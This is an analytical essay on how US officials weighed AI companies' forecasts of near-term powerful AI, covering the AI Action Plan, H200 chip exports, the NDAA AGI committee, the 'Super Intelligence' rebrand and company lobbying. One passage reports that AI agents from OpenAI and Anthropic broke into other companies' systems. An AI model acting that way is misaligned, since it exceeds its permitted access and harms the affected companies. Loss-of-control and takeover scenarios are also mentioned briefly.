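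Sullivan's view of the forecast as a "distinct possibility" is a reasonable way to use it without believing its date. A government that gives Anthropic a one-in-ten chance of being right may still have good reason to prepare, just as it prepares for a pandemic that probably won't come this year. But Sullivan gave no number, and "distinct possibility" could mean 10% or 40%. A government might spend very different amounts on those two risks.

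He preferred work that would be useful on either timeline. He wanted to start with AI's role in cyberattacks and biological weapons, and with better social insurance for people whose jobs it disrupts. He also took the risk of losing control of AI seriously, but felt less equipped to address it. He thought solving the nearer problems would give governments practice for this harder one. Governments would have less than two years to get that practice if powerful AI arrived in early 2027.

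Sullivan had drawn on more than the companies' claims. He had met the leaders of all the frontier laboratories, but also investors, academics, and technologists who were sceptical of AI. Demonstrations early in his time in office had made an impression on him, because seeing a model work affected him differently from hearing it described. He admitted that he had used AI tools much less in office than he did afterwards, even though he was working on AI policy every day.

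Sullivan said that he had a hard time getting his head round ideas in Anthropic's forecast such as self-improving AI leading to a "nation of geniuses in a data center", a slight misquotation of Amodei. He had "huge respect and admiration" for Amodei, but when Labenz interpreted *Machines of Loving Grace* as recommending something close to regime change in China, he rejected regime change as a goal of American policy. Sullivan evidently trusted Amodei's sincerity but did not treat him as an authority on every subject he wrote about.

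### What officials could see for themselves

Sullivan, the national security adviser, stressed to Axios that AI, unlike atomic weapons, was being developed privately, outside the system of security clearances. His position may therefore not have given him knowledge of AI that the public lacked.

Ball, a less senior official, described the same problem. He was senior policy adviser at OSTP for about four months in 2025 and the main staff writer of the AI Action Plan. Soon after he left, he told Labenz in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan* that he didn't know "tremendously more" than Labenz about what went on inside the laboratories. He thought Labenz might even know more, because his own contacts with researchers had weakened while he was in government.

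Part of the difficulty was procedural. Ball said that officials must follow many rules when asking a company for non-public information to settle a policy question. He also found that he had no time to think, and advised anyone taking a policy job to work out their ideas beforehand. An adviser in that position is unlikely to reconstruct Anthropic's forecast from the evidence.

Ball, the Action Plan's main author, read "many, many" of the roughly 10,000 public comments on it, so he probably saw the companies' submissions. He also met hundreds of people, perhaps more than a thousand, while preparing the plan. He spoke most warmly of the heartfelt comments from individuals, and he didn't single out anyone's forecast when describing the process.

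Labenz asked how the administration saw the different companies, and mentioned a rumour that OpenAI told people what they wanted to hear. Ball would not speak for his colleagues, but said Anthropic had a good reputation in the intelligence community. He said this was because it had invested early in getting its models onto classified networks, which takes difficult technical work and staff with top secret clearances. He added that Google had done such work too.

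Anthropic's reputation as a good supplier has little to do with whether its forecasts are accurate. Intelligence officers had learned that the company would put effort into serving them and that its products ran on their computers. They may well have listened to Amodei more readily because of this.

### Ball's later and slower version

In autumn 2025 Ball gave his own forecast on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit. He put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 or even 90%. He expected general superintelligence in five to ten years, "maybe a little bit longer". He thought AI would become reliably better than the best humans in one to ten years, depending on the field.

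The low end of that last range falls in late 2026, the start of Anthropic's forecast window. But Anthropic forecast Nobel-level ability in most fields at once, while Ball expected some fields to take until about 2035. His forecast was therefore closer to Hassabis's than to Amodei's, though Ball was forecasting superintelligence and Hassabis was forecasting AGI.

Ball's main disagreement with the companies' boldest claims was about what would happen once such a system existed. He doubted that intelligence alone could solve every problem, because AI also needs access to the physical world, and organisations replace their equipment slowly. The armed forces, for example, have nuclear submarines they don't plan to retire until the 2050s. He thought it would take 15 or 20 years to connect the military's equipment through a common operating system, even if the effort succeeded. When asked about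 handing military decisions to AI, he said that in government he had faced the opposite problem of getting the military to use current AI at all.

Ball was also wary of regulating early, because rules written before anyone understands a problem can lock a country into a bad arrangement. Anthropic, by contrast, used its forecast that powerful AI would arrive soon to argue for tests and transparency. Ball accepted much of the companies' forecast, and thought AI might upset the balance between capital and labour and so harm people's wellbeing, but he still opposed most of the proposed rules.

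### Distrust of the companies, left and right

Ball thought that distrust of technology companies affected people in opposite ways. He said some AI ethics advocates on the progressive left could not accept that AGI was near, because they would have to believe that "Big Tech is actually about to do something meaningful". In his view, they assumed the product was hype because they disliked the companies.

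Ball saw people on the right who distrusted the AI companies and were starting to take their claims more seriously. Conservatives who believed that YouTube had censored them noticed that its owner, Google, was now building Gemini. They were nervous about the money going into AI and the capabilities that companies were promising. Ball admitted that people like him often worried them more by telling them that in ten years AI would underlie everything they did. He thought that many on the right had regarded loss of control as "lefty doomer stuff" a year earlier and were now starting to think about it.

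Ball is a conservative describing his opponents on the left, who might give better reasons for their doubts than he does. But he is probably right that people can be suspicious of a company without doubting its forecasts. Someone who thinks Google is greedy and powerful may find it quite plausible that Google will build something dangerous.

The clearest sign that members of Congress took AGI seriously was Raja Krishnamoorthi's planned AGI Safety Act. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, a newsletter issue from the week of the June 2025 hearing, praised the committee's members for asking questions it considered unthinkable months earlier. Krishnamoorthi wanted no American or Chinese AI released "until we know it's safe". He could hold that position while believing only that AGI was possible, so it doesn't show that he believed the date Clark forecast. The most alarmed remarks that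 Transformer quoted, from Jill Tokuda and Dusty Johnson, were replies to Beall.

Transformer conceded that its optimism might be wishful thinking, since Congress also seemed ready to bar states from regulating AI for a decade. A month later, Sullivan said that a few members of Congress understood how much AI would change, but most members' bills, hearings and public statements still lacked urgency.

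He didn't think better demonstrations would fix this. He thought Congress acts on complicated subjects only after a real-world event, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, mass job losses in an important industry, or a rival country announcing a new weapon. If so, members could believe a forecast completely and still do nothing. Altman offered a similar explanation in September 2026, when he told Axios he had expected Congress to set up a "basic framework" after his 2023 testimony. He attributed Congress's failure to do so to the speed of the technology and the difficulty of regulating the right things, not to disbelief.

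### Sacks, Krishnan and the claim that the forecasts had failed

Sacks, a technology investor who was Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, declared on 9 August 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as reported in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). The full post, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in *David Sacks is correct* (2025), attacks the idea of a "rapid take-off". In that story one company's model reaches AGI, improves itself, leaves its rivals behind and soon becomes a godlike superintelligence. Sacks thought three facts contradicted it:

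- the leading models had similar scores on standard tests;
- companies kept overtaking one another with each release;
- models were developing different strengths, in coding or mathematics for example, instead of one model becoming best at everything.

These are good reasons to think that no take-off was under way in August 2025. They are weaker evidence about the future, because in most accounts a take-off starts only once AI can do most of the work of AI research. They are also almost no evidence against the companies' forecasts, because Amodei's definition of powerful AI doesn't require one company to be ahead. Under that definition, three rivals could each have a "country of geniuses" in the same month.

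Sacks didn't attribute the failed narrative to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Later in the post, he wrote that AI models could not set their own objectives at all, and that people had to prompt them heavily, check the results and repeat this to get anything of business value. If so, the models of the time were a long way from working unsupervised for days or weeks, as Amodei's definition requires, but Anthropic's forecast window was still more than a year away. Sacks also called apocalyptic predictions of job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself", the closest he came in the post to judging the companies' claims.

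He also hedged, writing that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change" and praising the strong improvement in the companies' models. Fortune (2025) placed him near Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell, in a middle position between Nvidia chief executive Huang and Amodei.

Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, went further and said on social media that the idea that AGI would arrive any time soon had been "disproven", according to *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (Zvi, 2025). Zvi, a newsletter writer, compared such claims to telling someone in February 2020 that Covid was a false alarm because nobody they knew had caught it. He complained that officials, when pressed, would rule out AGI only in the very near term, but would then make policy as though it were decades away.

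Zvi's logic was right because none of the forecast dates had passed when he wrote on 9 September 2025. Anthropic's window was over a year away, Hassabis's earliest estimate was early 2028, and Altman's forecast ran until January 2029. Krishnan could have argued that progress had been too slow for those dates to be likely, but that would have been a judgement about a trend, like Buchanan's. People could reasonably have disagreed with it, and it could not have disproved the forecasts.

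AI 2027, a forecast from outside the companies, added to the confusion. It is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several co-authors, in which AGI arrives in 2027 and may then destroy humanity. Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Vice President JD Vance had mentioned it by name. After one of its creators moved the date back, Krishnan was angry, according to Marcus, that he had been sold "a bill of goods". Marcus had criticised the scenario from the start, which may have influenced how he described Krishnan's reaction.

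The postponement gave officials some reason to lower their confidence in 2027, because a prominent believer in that date had lowered his own. But Kokotajlo and his colleagues did not speak for Anthropic and could not withdraw its forecast. Vance's mention of the scenario shows that he knew of it, but not that he believed it. Sullivan read it, sent it to a great many people and called technologists to ask how accurate it was. Some told him that it was totally credible and others that it was less so, which is presumably part of why he came to see it as a possibility but did not settle on a date.

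### What moved in 2026

Ball's public position became more urgent in February 2026. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he wrote that America's main laboratories "have begun" automating large parts of their research and engineering. He predicted that within a year or two each laboratory's effective workforce would grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI systems working to make themselves smarter.

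This forecast resembles Amodei's country of geniuses, but with hundreds of thousands of workers instead of millions, and arriving by early 2028. It doesn't strictly contradict Ball's earlier forecast of superintelligence in five to ten years, because a large automated workforce might still be worse than the best humans at many things. But he now expected enormous changes inside the laboratories almost as soon as Anthropic did.

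He argued from something he said was already happening, not from the companies' dates. But outsiders depend heavily on the laboratories to know how much of their research AI is doing, so his argument was less independent of the companies than Buchanan's, which relied on the trend in released models. The version that his think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, published on 5 February says that the laboratories "will have begun" the automation, which would make his opening claim a forecast too. The wording may be an editing mistake.

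The Trump administration's behaviour also changed. A year after Sacks and Krishnan had dismissed a rapid advance to AGI, it was reviewing OpenAI's Astra before release. Officials could want to examine an existing model that its maker considered dangerous without believing any forecast, so the review doesn't show that they had changed their minds. The warnings about Mythos also concerned an existing model, so officials could act on them for the same reason. Sacks had based his own argument on existing models, and he could have supported a review of Astra without changing his view of take-off.

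The administration also did not publicly pick a side between the companies' messages. At the G20 meeting of ministers in September 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick talked with Huang, who warned against fear, at breakfast and with Altman at lunch. Altman presented OpenAI as "the pragmatic centrists" and told Axios that "doomerism" in pursuit of power or control was really bad. "Doomerism" was Sacks's insult, but Altman still asked governments to prepare for much more capable models.

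### Speaking for a president, and then for a company

Sacks and Krishnan spoke as members of an administration that wanted to build AI quickly and beat China. Their posts may have been sincere, but they are also arguments for that policy. Ball said that a White House staff member's job was to carry out the president's vision, and that staff who quietly followed their own judgement would have little success. While in office, he could not share speculative ideas publicly the way he had every week in his newsletter, because such ideas from a government official might upset a trade negotiation or frighten a company.

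Axios wrote in January 2025 that Biden's senior officials talked in public about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but were "unusually blunt" in private that keeping China from winning mattered above everything else. An official with that priority had a reason to take short timelines seriously even if the evidence for them was weak, because being unprepared would have been a worse mistake than preparing too early.

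Buchanan, Sullivan and Ball provide most of the detail because former officials can speak more freely. But they were describing their own past judgement after learning more about how AI had developed. Sullivan gave his podcast interview more than six months after he left office. He may have been as balanced about 2027 in the White House as he was in that interview, but the warning he gave Axios as he was leaving sounded more alarmed.

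Some of these officials also want to work in the industry. Sullivan told Axios that he hoped to work on the problem in the private sector, though he was a Harvard professor when he spoke to Labenz. Ball went to OpenAI, as Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported on 18 June. He said he chose the company because many of the key breakthroughs "on the path to transformative AI" had happened there.

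Dean Ball's team at OpenAI works closely with technical staff to judge where capabilities will be in six to twelve months, according to the programme notes for The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. The team is separate from Lehane's lobbying department, and Ball says he will keep an independent public voice. He can now see inside a laboratory, as he could not at the White House, but he works for the company whose forecasts he would be judging. His remarks about information asymmetry date from ten months before the move, but his essay on automated research dates from only four months before it, so a reader might want to discount the essay a little.

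## What governments did with the forecasts

Decisions are better evidence of what a government believed than interviews, because acting on a forecast means giving up money, votes or trade, while praising or dismissing it does not. This applies only when the belief is a likely reason for the decision. By that standard, there is little sign that the Trump administration planned for powerful AI to arrive by early 2027.

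### What a believer would do

In the spring of 2025, a government that accepted Anthropic's date had less than two years to prepare. It would probably have hurried to:

- keep advanced chips out of China, because chips sold in 2025 would still be running in 2027;
- give its own testers staff, computers and guaranteed access to unreleased models;
- favour power plants that companies could finish by 2027;
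- prepare for large job losses among office workers;
- decide who would control such systems, and what the armed forces would do if a rival built them first.

The main weakness of this test is that governments also do most of these things for other reasons. A president who wants cheap electricity and construction jobs will speed up permits for power lines whatever he thinks about AGI.

Suppose an observer sees a 20% chance that the government expects powerful AI by 2027. If 95% of governments that expect it would speed up permits, and 90% of those that don't would too, faster permits should raise the observer's estimate only to about 21%. An action that 50% of the first group would take, but only 5% of the second, should raise it to about 71%. These percentages are only illustrations, but few of the administration's decisions look much more likely from a government that expects powerful AI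 by 2027 than from one that doesn't.

Inaction is also hard to interpret, if Sullivan was right that Congress waits for a disaster before it acts on complicated subjects.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025, opens with an introduction signed by Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, who was acting as national security adviser. They wrote that AI would bring an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once", but didn't say when. They also promised that AI would improve Americans' lives by "complementing their work—not replacing it". That promise is hard to reconcile with the forecast of millions of copies of a Nobel-level worker, although politicians might make it whatever they expected.

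The plan's recommendations, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), don't use the terms AGI or superintelligence. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* noted at the time that the plan "conspicuously avoids" AGI. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, supported the focus on competitiveness but raised the concern that this omission left the country exposed to machines that might one day become smarter than the people who made them.

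The White House came closest to a forecast when it warned that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", for example in cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also wanted military and intelligence data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable states, partly because AI could later have "vastly expanded capabilities". And it recommended that the Pentagon arrange priority access to companies' computing power in a national emergency. A government would want these measures if it expected AI to decide a conflict, but also if its armed forces simply used a lot of cloud computing.

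Other recommendations suit a slower timetable. The White House thought the bottleneck was slow adoption by large organisations, especially in fields such as healthcare, and not necessarily a lack of good models. Among new energy sources, it favoured advanced geothermal power, nuclear fission and nuclear fusion, which were unlikely to supply much extra electricity by 2027, though it also proposed quicker measures, such as keeping old power plants open and using existing backup generators. To find electricians and other workers for data centres, it wanted programmes reaching middle-school children, who would mostly start work in the 2030s.

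The table compares the plan with what the companies had asked OSTP for in March.

| Request | Who made it | What the White House recommended | Dependence on a near date |
|---|---|---|---|
| More power and faster permits | All three | Exemptions from environmental review, federal land for data centres, grid upgrades; no gigawatt target | Low, except for Anthropic's 2027 target |
| Federal testing of frontier models | All three | Evaluations by CAISI in partnership with developers | Moderate |
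| More AI in government | All three | Access to frontier models for all staff who could benefit; easier purchasing | Low |
| Federal law overriding state AI laws | OpenAI, Google | No override; agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some funds | Low |
| Protection for training on copyrighted work | OpenAI, Google | Nothing | Low |
| Easier exports to friendly countries | OpenAI, Google | Export packages of American chips, models and software for allies | Low |
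| Tighter chip controls, including on the H20 | Anthropic | Better enforcement, location checks on chips, controls on more chipmaking parts; no mention of the H20 | High |
| Protection of AI companies against theft | Anthropic | Joint work by security agencies and developers | Moderate |
| Better economic data | Anthropic | Studies of AI's effect on jobs, and a research hub to plan for a range of outcomes | Low |

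The White House was most willing to adopt requests that all three companies had made, and these would make sense even if AGI were 20 years away. The research hub is the closest thing to a response to an uncertain forecast, because its staff would have to consider both a large and a small impact from AI. The same passage also includes requests for retraining and more data, but no plan for a sudden loss of office jobs.

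Anthropic welcomed much of this, including the support for research into how models work and how to control them, the support for rapid retraining of displaced workers, and the White House's promise to ask which federal rules were hindering AI, the question that OpenAI answered in October. Its main complaints were that the plan did not require companies to publish their safety testing and assessments of what their models could do, and that the administration had just decided to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China.

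Anthropic's response also gave no date, saying only that powerful AI systems would be developed "in the coming years". Four months earlier, the company had told the public to expect them in late 2026 or early 2027. Officials can hardly be blamed for leaving out the date when Anthropic did not press it in discussing the government's main AI strategy.

The silence of *America's AI Action Plan* on AGI is weaker evidence of what its writers believed. Dean Ball, its main staff writer, predicted that autumn that superintelligence would arrive in five to ten years. In his newsletter, he described the plan's aim as finding what the government could do in the near term to advance American interests in the long term. He may have believed in AGI and still kept it out of a document that three senior officials had to sign.

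### Chips for China

The administration's decisions on chips are a better test of whether it believed the forecasts, because Anthropic's case against selling chips to China depended heavily on when powerful AI would arrive.

In April 2025, about a month after Anthropic had asked for controls on the H20, the administration stopped Nvidia from selling it to China. Three months later it said it would license the H20 and a similar chip from AMD. Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* links the reversal to bargaining over tariffs. If officials had stopped the sales because they expected powerful AI in 2027, that date was closer by July, and they had even more reason to keep the sales stopped.

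Trump went further on 8 December, when he said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. Six days earlier, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic had urged the Senate to resist this. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes the H200 as Nvidia's second-best AI chip. It is about six times as powerful as the H20, according to an estimate in the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). According to California Insider's *Lawmakers Probe Trump Approval of Nvidia AI Chips Sales to China*, members of Congress who opposed the decision pointed out that companies were using the H200 to produce frontier AI with military applications.

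On 13 January 2026 the Commerce Department put the new policy into a rule. Officials had previously refused licences to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China by default, but would now judge each application separately (Roy 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Some House members feared that this would weaken America's lead in AI, particularly if officials did not enforce the reviews strictly (Nextgov 2026, *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200*).

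Eight days later the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to require export licences for advanced chips, ban the most powerful ones from going to countries of concern, and let Congress block individual licences. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, said the issue was "the future of military warfare". Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported that Sacks opposed the bill because it would restrict the president. The vote shows that concern about Chinese computing power was strong in both parties. It doesn't show whether members expected powerful AI in 2027, because members who worried about Chinese weapons in 2035 could have voted the same way.

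Few H200s reached China for months. On 24 February, a Commerce Department official told the same committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any there (Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026)). On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told the committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). He also described the quantity as "very small" (Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026)).

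Kessler's statement concerned deliveries, and the committee later released the much larger number of chips his department had approved. By 11 May the department had licensed 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. According to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, three companies that the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military. If the estimate of six to one is right, the approved chips would have roughly the computing power of 5.3 million H20s.

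The approvals are better evidence than the deliveries of what American officials were willing to risk, because deliveries also depended on Nvidia and China. Within days of Trump's December announcement, Sacks said China was "rejecting" the H200. Nvidia said licensing had taken more than half a year and came with strict conditions.

In November 2026 Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, although it still had licences. The same week, the administration blocked Chinese companies from using the newest American chips remotely. Chhabra had asked for an end to remote access nearly a year earlier, but the government acted after a controversy over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplied computing power to Chinese firms. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the US did not need to further limit sales of older Nvidia chips to China.

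### Why a believer might still sell

Amodei said powerful AI would run as millions of copies. Each copy needs computing power, so a country's chips would limit how many it could run. If China built or stole such a model in 2027, every H200 it had bought in 2026 would let it run more copies. A government that expected this should have been very reluctant to sell China the chips.

Anthropic had made a more technical version of the argument about the H20 in July 2025. Newer "reasoning" models give better answers when they have more computing power. A chip reads large amounts of data from its memory to produce each word, so the speed of that memory limits how much reasoning the model can do. Huawei, the main Chinese chipmaker, had chips with more raw power than the H20, but no Chinese chip had memory as fast, and Huawei was struggling to make enough chips of any kind. The H20 therefore gave China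 faster memory than it could get at home, even though the chip looked weak when measured by raw power, as was usual.

Someone could accept all of this and still approve the sales. If Chinese companies depend on American chips, Huawei earns less money to improve its own, and Washington keeps a supply that it can later cut off. Sacks apparently had something like this in mind, because he said that China was outfoxing American strategy by turning down the H200. Anthropic had already argued in July, when the chip in question was the H20, that China's government would pursue self-reliance whatever it could buy. Anthropic's argument seems stronger if powerful AI is two years away, because lost sales would have very little time to hurt Huawei, while China could use the chips at once.

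An official who believed the forecasts might also think that the best chips will decide the race and that selling the second best is safe. Or he might agree with Sacks that no company was about to leave the others far behind, in which case a few hundred thousand extra chips would not be decisive. Trump may have cared more about the 25% payment and a better trade deal than about a risk he considered remote.

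These positions are coherent, so the approvals don't prove that the administration rejected Anthropic's date, but they make it less likely that the administration had accepted it. A government that expected a country of geniuses within a year or so would be much less likely to license nearly 900,000 chips for its main rival than one that expected ordinary progress.

### AGI in the defence act

In December 2025, Congress required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, under Section 1535 of the annual defence authorisation act. A Senate bill of July 2025 had called it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee (LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2604* (2025)). The act changed the name but kept AGI among the committee's duties.

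According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the members must:

- write a policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence";
- analyse the forecast path of the technologies that could lead to AGI, over several time horizons;
- assess whether America's adversaries are pursuing AGI, and how to defend against it;
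- work out how commanders would keep control of such systems and override them.

The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair the committee, which also includes the second-ranking officers of most of the armed services. It has to meet at least every three months and publish the unclassified part of a report by 31 January 2027.

This is better evidence that officials took the forecasts seriously than anything in the Action Plan, because a legislature that considered AGI a fantasy would have little reason to give such senior people this job. But it doesn't show that Congress believed Anthropic's date. The act contains no date for AGI and covers several time horizons. The report is due in the middle of the period when Anthropic had told the public to expect powerful AI, which would be very late for a first plan. Congress also didn't define AGI, so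 the committee will have to decide what it is planning for.

The committee was also a small part of a large act, in which Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold counted nearly two dozen provisions about AI, many of them meant to speed up the military's use of AI. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the April deadline, and the law does not require it to publish anything before the report.

The Pentagon's record on an earlier oversight job is not encouraging. In 2022 it assigned one office to oversee responsible use of AI. By February 2026 that office had filled three of its ten posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Hiring people costs more than creating a committee of officers who already have other jobs, so the empty posts may be the better guide to the Pentagon's priorities.

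### "Super Intelligence" becomes an official name

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official communications wherever the law allows. The order's stated reason is that the old term no longer reflects what the technology can do (El Cronista, *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*). In November the Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the Super Intelligence Office and said its mission was the same (Military AI, *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'*, 2026). *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reported that some experts found the term more aspirational than accurate.

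The new name, "Super Intelligence", makes official language nearly useless as evidence of what officials believe. In a federal document written after September 2026, the term may refer to software that sorts invoices, which is nothing like what Bostrom meant by superintelligence. Trump could have chosen the name because he thought AI had become astonishingly capable, because it sounded better, or for both reasons.

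Executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the same day: Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. They agreed to internal checks, risk assessments and reviews by "independent auditors", who would assess whether AI systems worked as their designers intended. They also agreed to try to stop their systems from hacking into other systems in unintended ways, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

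The part of the Accord about hacking responds to incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had already reported, in which their AI agents broke into other companies' systems. The Accord is voluntary and appears to have no legal force. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president, speaking at the White House that day, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

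Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. It is meant to keep America ahead and to handle the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organisations, among others. Trump gave it no timetable and didn't say what powers it would have. Clayton said the group would examine existing law and what Congress might do, and pointed to how financial regulators had developed risk models with banks and other firms.

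Putting the head of the intelligence agencies in charge suggests that Trump saw AI as a matter of national security. But he had also called warnings about AI a "hoax" and ruled out federal regulation, even as he described the technology as bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the internet. He seems to have accepted the companies' claims about how important AI would be while rejecting much of what they said about its dangers.

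Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said on 23 September that AI was "accelerating quite rapidly" and that slowing down would be unilateral disarmament. He said that up to two million people a week were using the Pentagon's AI platform, and that about 80,000 people in the department had used AI before the platform launched. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reported that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill the same day to pause the development of advanced AI until safeguards were in place. Stanley and Sanders may have had similar expectations about how fast AI would improve, since each man's policy makes more sense if progress is fast.

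### Model testing after Mythos

The Action Plan had already given CAISI the job of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. It also recommended that CISA, the agency responsible for civilian cyber defense, revise its instructions for responding to attacks so that security chiefs would consult CAISI and other AI officials where appropriate. The White House had identified the right danger in 2025, but it hadn't made sure that CISA would have access to the models. Nine months after the plan, when Anthropic was letting some agencies use the Mythos preview, CISA still couldn't use it.

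By September 2026 the administration had a more regular procedure, the voluntary pre-release review it used for OpenAI's Astra. Mythos probably contributed to the change, since it had shown how much could depend on which agencies a company chose to give access. But without a published framework, it is hard to know which agencies take part or how they respond to a serious problem. Officials apparently still could not require a company to submit a model.

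The Trump administration seems to have settled on this procedure only after seeing a dangerous model, whereas a government that believed the forecasts of March 2025 would have wanted it before one existed. Waiting is defensible if danger grows gradually and each model gives some warning of the next. It is much riskier if one model can be far more capable than the last, because the first warning may then be a model that is already dangerous.

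Britain funded testing earlier, announcing £100 million in April 2023 for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in 2025. The announcement came a month before Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis in Downing Street, so that meeting can't have prompted it. The government also wanted to build up British capability and encourage businesses and public services to use AI, so the funding isn't clear evidence that officials expected powerful AI soon. But it gave Britain a team that could examine new models from 2023 onwards, whichever company's forecast turned out to be right.

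## What the companies stood to gain, and what that does to their credibility

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would all gain if people believed that very capable AI was close, whether or not it was. The biggest benefit would come from investors.

### What a near date could help them get

| Benefit | Why a near date helps | Which companies gain |
|---|---|---|
| Federal contracts | Agencies buy early so as not to fall behind | All three sell to the government |
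| Power and permits | Ordinary approvals may take longer than the time left | OpenAI through Stargate, Google as a builder of data centres, Anthropic as a renter of them |
| Preemption of state laws | Fifty legislatures look too slow for an emergency | OpenAI and Google, which asked for it |
| Copyright relief | Negotiating licences would take too long | OpenAI and Google, which asked for it, and Anthropic without asking |
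| Chip controls on China | Chips sold now would still be running when powerful AI arrives | Anthropic most clearly; Google would also lose some cloud business |
| Investment | Profits that come sooner are worth more today | OpenAI and Anthropic, which need outside money, and Google as a shareholder in Anthropic |

Anthropic was silent on copyright in 2025, but it may still have had something to gain on the issue. That September it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had taken from pirate websites.

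Direct sales to the government are small. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave each of the three companies a contract worth up to $200 million. The full $200 million would be about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, which was $33.24 billion according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). But a government contract also reassures other customers. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025) quotes Tony Samp, a lobbyist whose clients include OpenAI, calling the US government "a public validator of new technology approaches".

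Investors offer far more. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, and another $26 billion from a private sale to companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet. It needs the money because it has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. The value of its shares depends heavily on when future profits arrive. At a discount rate of 15% a year, a profit that arrives seven years later than expected is worth about 62% less today.

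The Tech Portal valued Google's stake in its rival Anthropic at more than $100 billion. Google therefore gains if investors accept Anthropic's date, even though Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has given a later date for AGI.

### What they spend on lobbying

| Company | Federal lobbying, January–June 2026 | Federal lobbying, July–September 2026 | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | $2.11 million | $33.24 billion, January–September 2026 |
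| OpenAI | $2.22 million | $1.53 million | About $13 billion, 2025 |
| Google | More than $3 million a quarter | More than $3 million a quarter | About $350 billion, 2024 (Alphabet) |

PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) gives the figures for the first half of the year, and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives those for the third quarter. Google's figure is its usual level of spending, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), and includes lobbying on subjects such as online advertising that have little to do with AGI. OpenAI's revenue figure is the one the press reported for 2025, which is old for a company growing this quickly.

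Anthropic and OpenAI each set a company record for lobbying spending in the third quarter. Three years earlier, Anthropic had only just registered to lobby and spent at least $50,000 in a quarter, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). But Anthropic still spends only about $1 on lobbying for every $8,000 of revenue. Lobbying is so cheap for these companies that the amounts are weak evidence of how much they hope to gain from it.

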